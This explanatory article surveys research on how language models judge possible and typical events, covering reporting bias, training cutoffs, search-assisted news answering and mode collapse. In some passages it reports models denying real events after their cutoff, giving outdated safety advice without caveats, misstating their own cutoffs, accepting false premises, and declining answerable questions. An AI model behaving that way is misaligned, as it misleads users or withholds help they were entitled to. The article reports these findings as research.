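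None of the three collections contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the study did not test the vector for that distinction on new kinds of sentences. Scores on that vector correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to separate the impossible from the inconceivable. But the inconceivable sentences they used to make the vector have an abstract noun where a physical object should be, such as a sigh in place of a freezer. A vector that reflected only whether the noun was concrete would probably show the same correlation.

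A direction can also predict a label without the model using it. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that models do use the directions they found, since adding the vectors inside two models made the models' writing stranger in roughly the intended order. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gives the same caution about logical impossibility after a small study of the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The study used 85 statements, such as one that a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A linear classifier using the model's representations separated coherent statements from the others with an accuracy of 0.79, averaged over the two groups so that guessing scores 0.5. The model's own answers scored only 0.67 because it called most statements paradoxes, including many of the coherent ones. However, Lee wrote every coherent statement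 as a control for an incoherent one, so the classifier may have detected something besides coherence.

### Five years awake

People don't always agree on whether an event is possible, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how people's answers would divide. They gave each sentence three scores, using the vectors for probable against improbable, improbable against impossible, and impossible against inconceivable. They used a logistic regression, a formula that converts the scores into a probability. They fitted it to people's answers for all but one sentence and used it to predict the answers for the remaining one. A similar regression used only the sentence's probability.

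The results below are for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The first column of figures is the share of adults who said the event was possible, and the other two are predictions of that share.

| Event | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
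| Staying awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from sentence probability barely change from one sentence to the next. They put staying awake for five years slightly above staying awake for five hours, and cleaning a cloud not far below cleaning a road. The predictions from the vectors follow people's answers much more closely, with an average error of 0.08 across the six sentences, compared with 0.37 for sentence probability. They give an intermediate value to staying awake for five days, on which people were almost evenly split.

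The vectors' predictions are more accurate for the cloud than for staying awake for five years. The prediction for staying awake that long is 0.25, five times the share of people who thought it possible. This may be because a cloud is a different sort of thing from a car or a road, whereas the sentences about staying awake differ only in a unit of time. To judge five years impossible, a model has to represent roughly how long a person can go without sleep.

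The regressions produced these numbers by learning from people's answers how to convert the scores into predictions, so the numbers aren't the model's own estimates of what is possible. Lepori and colleagues also chose the six sentences as illustrations. The regression on vectors had three inputs instead of one, but regressions with three inputs from random directions, or from the main directions of variation in ordinary text, fitted people's answers less well across their three datasets. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters also had the lowest score, 17 per cent, on Michaelov and colleagues' hardest pairs. A model's sentence probabilities can therefore be very misleading even when the model contains information that predicts people's judgements well.

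### When the distinctions appear, and from what text

Lepori and colleagues examined copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved during training to see when each distinction appeared. The vectors could first separate inconceivable sentences from all the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The distinctions appeared in the same order from a model's early layers to its later ones, and from smaller models to larger ones.

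Hu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier model, OLMo-7B, whose surprisals also separated improbable from impossible events last. Young children often call improbable events impossible, but Hu and colleagues warn against treating a model's training as a parallel to child development. The order in which the distinctions appear fits Saxe and colleagues' result that simple networks learn stronger distinctions first, but nobody has measured how strong these distinctions are in a language model's training text.

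The categories don't appear to reflect how often the sentences occur. Lepori and colleagues, citing an estimate by Hu and colleagues, describe the original sentences as about equally frequent in text across the four categories. But Hu and colleagues counted only the endings, and the inconceivable ones were more common than the others because they included common words such as "yesterday". That should have lowered their surprisal, yet they had the highest surprisal.

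A model that works entirely by counting provides better evidence. It takes the longest run of words leading up to the ending that also appears in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and looks up how often each token came next. To avoid probabilities of zero, it adds 0.1 to every count. Suppose the run occurs 50 times and neither "fire" nor "yesterday" ever follows it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each gets a probability of 0.1/(50 + 3,200), or about 0.00003. In Hu and colleagues' test, this model's results did not differ significantly between any neighbouring pair of the four categories.

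OLMo-7B learned from the same collection of text, yet its surprisals came to separate them, so the difference must come from how the two models use that text. Unlike a table of word sequences, a neural network can apply what it learned from one sentence to another that it has never seen. For instance, it might combine text about fire heating things with text about cold drinks.

Neither study identifies which text the models learned these distinctions from. It might have been explanations of how things work, fantasy stories in which characters remark on the impossible, or millions of ordinary sentences that show which kinds of noun follow "using" or "inside". Even the ordinary sentences are an uneven record of the world, since people tend to write about what is worth mentioning. The saved copies of OLMo show when a distinction appeared, but each copy had already learned from billions of tokens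 of mixed text. The researchers didn't remove any of that text to see which distinctions would disappear.

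## What happens when the training text omits the ordinary or stops at a date?

Language models learn about events from text. Writers often leave out what their readers already know, so common events can be rare in that text. The text also ends at some date, so it doesn't cover later events.

### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" only about 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". "Inhaled" was nearly six times as common as "exhaled", although everyone does both equally often. They call this mismatch between text and the world "reporting bias".

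They also compared mentions of crashes with transport statistics. The last column below divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the text also covers other countries and years. But plane crashes got about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes, a difference too large for this mismatch to explain.

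If an event happens with frequency f and people write about each occurrence r times on average, its frequency in text is proportional to f × r. A model that only matches these frequencies learns the product. More text makes its estimate more accurate but doesn't separate f from r.

A model can't correct reporting bias by assuming that whatever is rare in text is common in life. Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias, and they don't always work in the same direction. Writers try to be informative, so they mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. They also write about what interests people, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed, and hardly anyone reports a scratch on an arm, however unusual it is. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that because unlikely events are over-reported,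 models find it harder to tell them from likely ones.

However, text often conveys obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. Gordon and Van Durme proposed that programs for collecting common knowledge should look for sentences like these. A language model's training text includes such sentences too, and what the model learns from them may help it predict others.

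### The colour of bananas

Colour is a convenient test because people can say what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects. Language models' colour predictions matched the skewed frequencies in text more closely than they matched these judgements. In Google's collection of digitised books, for example, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranked green first when asked to complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas.

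Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-3 when the prompt included five worked examples. OpenAI didn't publish the model sizes, so the sizes given are estimates from outside the company.

| Source of the prediction | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
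|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in Google's books | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Among models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones matched the text counts more closely. The largest model agreed better with people, but its correlation with the counts was no higher. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the counts.

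The prompt mattered as well as the model's size. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was right 43 per cent of the time without examples in the prompt and 65 per cent with five. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so missing information can't explain all the failures without examples.

A likely reason is that reporting bias varies with context. Writers seldom call a banana yellow in passing, but a sentence that begins "most bananas are" will probably end with the usual colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how words such as "most" change what follows. They also point out that their counts covered only phrases of two or three words and didn't come from the models' training text. The larger models may have picked up typical colours from longer passages.

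### What captions leave out

Pictures show yellow bananas whether or not anyone mentions the colour, and Paik and colleagues found that training on images as well as text reduced the bias. But images don't reliably improve a model's knowledge of the physical world. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about the senses. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, did no better than text-only models, and performance was worst on the questions about sight.

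The captions may be part of the problem. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it and where they are standing. They searched training captions for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand. They estimated that 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, described a spatial relation visible in the picture. The figure was also 0.1 per cent for negation, 0.2 per cent for time and 1.7 per cent for counting. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2 per cent of captions.

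The team then tested CLIP models trained on LAION. These models score how well a caption fits an image. Given four captions that differed only in where they placed an object, the models chose correctly 26 to 31 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25. On negation they scored 12 to 13 per cent, well below chance. Each caption in the negation test said an object did "not" have some attribute, and three of the four were false because the object did have it. A model that ignores "not" will tend to pick one of those three. The models did much better at counting, which is more common in captions, although the counting images came from LAION.

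Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models that differed in size and training data. Scale didn't help with position or time. It helped very slightly with negation and more with counting. Even so, at that rate, matching people at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages improved only the negation score, from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent.

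The title is too strong for other kinds of model. LLaVA-1.5, which connects an image network to a language model, improved from 38 to 62 per cent on position when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1, one of several commercial models tested from 2024, scored 98 per cent on position and 97 per cent on time, but 65 per cent on negation. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether its high scores came from scale or better-chosen examples.

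Better instructions can get people to write down what they usually omit. In one study, people captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard image collection, two captions in 100 contained a real negation and two referred to time. When the instructions asked for negation and time, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. In the same study, LLaVA's counting accuracy rose from 50.7 to 54.4 per cent when the share of counting examples in a small additional training set was raised from 7 to 39 per cent. The gain was modest for such a large change in the data, but the model had already finished its main training.

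### A model whose text stops in 1930

Training text that stops at a particular date leaves out everything later, ordinary or not. Researchers can study the effect by moving the date far back. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Talkie learned from old text from the start, unlike modern models fine-tuned to answer as if they were in another century.

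To test how unexpected later history was to talkie, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They computed each description's surprisal in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Dividing by B, the length of the description in bytes, corrects for length. An ordinary English letter or space takes up one byte. Even a small difference in bits per byte can mean a large difference in probability. If two 100-byte descriptions score 1.2 and 1.4 bits per byte, their total surprisals are 120 and 140 bits, so the second is about a million times less probable.

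Levine and colleagues averaged the scores by decade. Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, most markedly for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The largest jump may have come later because the world of 1935 still had much in common with the world of 1930, and many of the same people were in the news. If the model only separated familiar years from unfamiliar ones, the largest jump should have come straight after 1930.

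Later material in the training text may also have delayed the rise. Some documents carried the wrong date, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. The team filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases but missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks would make events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising than they should be.

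The plateau is harder to interpret. Perhaps most of the names and institutions in a description are already unfamiliar by the 1960s, so later ones add little surprisal. Surprisal also reflects vocabulary and style, as it did for sentences about impossible events, and the way the newspaper describes events may vary by decade. We can't separate these effects from the missing history using the published graph, because it shows only talkie. Running the same descriptions through a modern model would help separate them.

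The team did build such a model for other tests. This "modern twin" has the same architecture as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on recent web pages. It did better than talkie on knowledge questions, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

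The twins' training texts differ in more than date. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe printed pages, and it made many errors. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors, but they are modern models and sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. The twins' texts also cover different subjects. Any of these differences could cause the remaining gap in knowledge.

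### More than one cutoff

Developers usually give a single cutoff date for a model, but its knowledge may thin out in stages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. The questions ask for facts that would have been hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one, and its grades agreed well with those of two people.

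The researchers put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden changes in the average. It chooses the dividing dates that minimise

(total error within the periods) + β × (number of dividing dates)

where β is a penalty that discourages needless divisions. Suppose the error is the squared distance from a period's average, and a model scores 1.5 on each of ten questions and 0.3 on each of the next ten. Treating them as one period gives an average of 0.9 and a total error of 7.2. Dividing them in the middle reduces the error to zero, so the algorithm does so if β is below 7.2.

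| Model (developer) | Detected drops | Average score in each period | Refusals after the last drop | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95% | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46% | August 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32% | July 2024 |

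Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may reflect separate stages of training, one on a large body of text ending in early 2023 and another on a smaller selection of later text. The drops could also have other causes. People keep writing about an event for years, so recent events have less coverage when a developer collects the data, and PELT could divide a gradual decline into steps.

The date of the first drop is also suspicious. It falls on 19 February 2023 for Claude Sonnet 4 and exactly a week later for Gemma 3 27B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two versions of Mistral Medium. The four companies that made these models are unlikely to have independently ended a stage of training so close together. They may have used a common source of text, or the questions may become harder at that point. Harder questions can't fully explain the drop, because xAI's Grok 4 kept an average of about 1.7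 until late 2024.

A model's answer about its own training cutoff is unreliable. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, and Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year before the date xAI states.

### Not knowing, doubting and denying

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A version of ChatGPT with a training cutoff of September 2024 denied it, while Claude searched the web and corrected itself.

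A model whose training text ended in September 2024 couldn't have learned of the capture from that text, and it could reasonably have considered the capture improbable, as most forecasters would have at the time. But neither is a good reason to deny that the capture happened, because text that ends before an event can't show that the event didn't happen.

Whether a model denies an event, guesses or admits ignorance depends heavily on post-training. Every model tested in LLMLagBench had instructions to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the questions about events after the last detected drop, while the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 declined only 13 per cent, though both lacked most of the facts. Size seems to matter too, since the larger Gemma declined 46 per cent. A model can also decline a question it could have answered.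 Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of questions about events before February 2023 and may have known some of the answers.

An assistant can rely on outdated information without denying anything. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model, whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff of October 2023. The model answered from older, less protective US standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

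A user's question is some evidence about what has happened. Suppose a model gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance of having occurred since its cutoff, and users are 2,000 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did as if it didn't. Once a user asks, the chance that it happened rises to about two in three by Bayes' rule. But people also ask about things that never happened. An assistant without search can't tell a surprising true event from a plausible false one, so if it becomes more willing to accept surprising true events, it will also accept more false ones.

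### How far search closes the gap

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day they made five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages. With search on, four of the chatbots answered more than 90 per cent correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69 per cent.

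When search was turned off, the chatbots' scores on the US and Canada questions fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so they could still work out many answers, often because the stories were about familiar people and continuing situations. Of 25 questions a day, Grok 4 got an average of 12.2 wrong without search and 0.8 with it.

By this measure, search closes most of the gap, but multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers compared formats on one day in April, average accuracy was 87 per cent with options and about 70 per cent without. Search also worked less well in Hindi, with 79 per cent accuracy compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English sources that gave different details. For instance, a BBC Hindi story said Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant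 sailors, while English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent.

Most of the errors occurred because a chatbot found the wrong source or no adequate source. In 8 per cent of the errors, or about 1 per cent of all answers, a chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. So chatbots seem to have seldom relied on outdated beliefs once they had the right evidence, although those beliefs could also have affected what they searched for. The breakdown is approximate because three language models classified the errors and all three agreed on only 55 per cent of them.

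False premises caused far more errors. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in some questions, for example by asking about the six survivors of an avalanche when the answer options described the nine victims. Four chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 78 per cent of the false premises but answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 noticed 59 per cent but answered 70 per cent correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

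## Why do chat models return to the same few answers?

Gaps in training text cause some of a language model's odd judgments about what is normal. But a chat model can also repeatedly give an answer that is rare in all its training data. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering. Each model received five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), and seven are occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and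 conductor). The last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno chose these words because they were frequent in the stories, so a high total was expected. The comparison with human writing is more informative. Among 272,600 stories that people posted on a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, 0.09 per cent mentioned a lighthouse.

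OLMo is the only one of the four models with public training data, so only its stories can be compared with that data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | Contemporary novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 52.7 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 21.7 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 108 | 0.0 |
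| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 10.1 | 5.5 |

The word "lighthouse" is about 190 times as frequent in OLMo's stories as in the fiction in its post-training data. It is even rarer in the pre-training fiction, at 4.6 mentions per million words. The four models also differ widely in the names they use, which the averages don't show. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of these names but mentions lighthouses most often of the four.

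Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data include any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0 per cent in the supervised stage (example answers) to 8.0 per cent in the preference stage (pairs of better and worse answers) and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement stage (rewards).

The increase suggests that the later stages may have pushed the model towards lighthouses, but doesn't prove that they did. Preference training makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, but Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, preference training would have given lighthouses no advantage.

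The researchers conjecture that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the post-training fiction contains one or the other, but a gentle story about a lighthouse keeper doesn't. Avoiding unsafe stories would raise the share of stories like this, but probably not by enough. If 4 per cent of stories contain one of the 11 words and a model avoids nine-tenths of the others, the share rises to about 29 per cent. To reach 88 per cent, the model would have to avoid more than 99 per cent of the others, including many harmless ones, so something else must be narrowing the choice.

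### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of mode collapse to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, an answer earns extra reward for being typical, whatever its other merits. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. Leaving out random noise, they write the reward for an answer y as

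r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

Here u(y) is how useful the answer y really is, p(y) is its probability under the base model (the language model before post-training), and α is the strength of the bias.

A common form of post-training looks for the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise gives each answer a probability q(y) proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Substituting the biased reward gives

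q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the base probabilities matter. Any positive α raises those probabilities to a power above 1, which widens the gaps between them. Suppose α is twice β, so the power is 3, and three jokes that raters find equally funny have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing by the total, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The first joke was two and a half times as likely as the third and is now nearly 16 times as likely.

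To test whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. In other collections of preferences, people preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

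This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is typical. Usefulness depends on more than correctness, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

The strength of the effect is also uncertain. The estimates of α use an answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of about 0.001 on the total. The power would then be much closer to 1 than in the joke example, unless β is very small.

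### Can typicality bias explain the lighthouse?

Raising probabilities to a power favours whatever was already most probable. This fits some cases well. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they repeatedly named states such as California and Texas, which are presumably among the most mentioned in training text. But lighthouses are rare in training text, so the same mechanism would seem to make them rarer.

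But what matters is how likely something is to follow a bare request for a story, which can be very different from how often it appears in all fiction. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story specify a character or a plot. OLMo's post-training fiction includes a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, which is weak evidence of what should follow "Write a story".

The mechanism also works on whole answers rather than themes. Suppose a base model can write two stories about lighthouses, each with a probability of 5 per cent, and 90 other stories, each with a probability of 1 per cent. Cubing the probabilities raises the lighthouse stories' share from 10 to about 74 per cent. A formulaic theme can therefore overtake a varied one that was much more common.

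So typicality bias could produce lighthouse stories if they were already the most likely individual answers to a bare request. If they weren't, the reward or the selection of training examples must have favoured lighthouses for some other reason, such as their safety. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test whether they were, which would require sampling stories from OLMo's base model with the same prompts.

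The names suggest that each developer's post-training has its own effect, since models that learned from broadly similar web text settled on different ones. Punctuation varies similarly. In the preprint *The Last Fingerprint*, independent researcher Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 chat models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and two Llama models used none, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight published essays by people. The base version of the smaller Llama model used 0.49 per 1,000 words, so Meta's post-training had removed the habit. Freeburg argues that other companies' post-training amplified a similar habit, but compared only this one base model with its post-trained version.

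### Variety lost before preference training

If raters' taste were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear when preference training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using saved versions of OLMo 3 from each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics and fiction, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

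The Think version reasons before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and learns only from rewards. The table shows how much the variety of answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised stage | Preference stage | Reinforcement stage | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
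| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of the missing variety before preference training. Its example answers came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. Instruct started from the supervised version of Think, but training on broader examples restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters as well as the training method, though the two versions differ in more than the number of sources.

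*Verbalized Sampling* also shows variety dropping before the preference stage. On a poetry task, a 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4 per cent for variety, falling to 20.8 per cent after the supervised stage and 10.8 per cent after the preference stage. Typicality bias could explain the second fall, but it could explain the first only indirectly, for instance if the example answers came from models that had learned from raters.

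Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent remained, so most of that loss was a loss of variety among correct answers.

For fiction, the measure of variety fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories among the 16 to about 2.6. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but it is itself a chat model and may share the preferences that narrowed the stories. The vocabulary of Think's stories became more varied as their meanings converged, so a reader who looked only at the wording could miss the convergence.

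### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A collapsed model may still contain information about the answers it no longer gives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of cases, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. When they asked it to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A every time. But when they asked for the distribution of answers in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

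The measure of error was total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. For example, a model that always answers A when the target is 70 per cent A has a distance of 0.3. Across five tasks, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it was simply asked to sample, and at least 0.43 with each of seven other sampling prompts. When it was asked to describe the distribution instead, the average was 0.03.

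That comparison favours description, because the prompts stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative. Some researchers replace survey respondents with a language model, giving it a description of a different person each time and pooling its answers. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, using 100 invented respondents. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real results was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o once per question to estimate how the public would answer.

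The researchers also put the same question to the same invented respondent 50 times. In 57 per cent of the combinations they tried, the answer never changed.

Sampling software can't easily undo this. Its temperature setting, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. On some of the tasks, the model's first choice was about a million times as probable as its second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

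Base models have this problem too, but post-training makes it worse. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Mistral's developer describes its post-training as supervised only, so preference training can't be the sole cause. A version of Qwen with extra pre-training on code but no instruction training sampled slightly better than the base model. In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 in the final model.

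Post-training probably contributes, because it often rewards a single best answer. Suppose the right answer is A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, with no way to tell which applies. A model that always answers A is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that gives A and B at those same rates is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Rewarding correct answers therefore favours the model that never answers B, even though the other reflects the frequencies better.

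### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues use a model's ability to describe a distribution to counter mode collapse. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks a model for several answers in one reply, each with its probability. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, or for jokes that each have a probability below 10 per cent. The method needs no further training, and in creative writing it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. On the poetry task, it kept variety at about 30 per cent after preference training, compared with 10.8 per cent for direct requests.

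People also noticed the difference. They rated the variety of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced most of the gain for jokes, but the probabilities seem to have helped more for poems and stories. Zhang and colleagues argue mathematically that probabilities should help. Without them, a user can only choose evenly from the list, while accurate probabilities make it possible to reproduce the base model's distribution. The argument doesn't establish that the stated probabilities are accurate.

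An independent test of verbalized sampling was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many right answers and allowed up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the right answers when simply asked for all of them, and 78 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. The figures for a small Llama model were 92 and 89 per cent.

Prompting does not change the model's default answers to simple requests, but developers can. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) tries banning overused names, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes further training.

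### When outputs become training data

A model can be trained on answers that other models wrote, as OLMo 3 was, and may pick up their habits along with their skills. This could help explain why lighthouses appear in stories by different companies' models. Hamilton and Mimno found the favoured words in preference data that they think all current models were probably trained on, but the other companies' data aren't public.

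Repeated training on model output can also lose rare cases. Suppose one healthy motor in a hundred is of an unusual type, and an engineer trains a new model on 100 simulated motors generated by the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the unusual type. If that happens and the engineer has thrown away the original data, neither the new model nor any model trained on its output can learn that the type exists.

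Common cases are affected too. If the engineer fits a bell curve to 100 temperatures, draws 100 new ones from it, fits another curve to those and so on, each estimate of the variance will be slightly too high or too low. These errors multiply. A 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves the variance 1 per cent lower, so over many rounds the curve tends to narrow. With 100 temperatures per round, the variance typically halves about every 70 rounds and eventually approaches zero.

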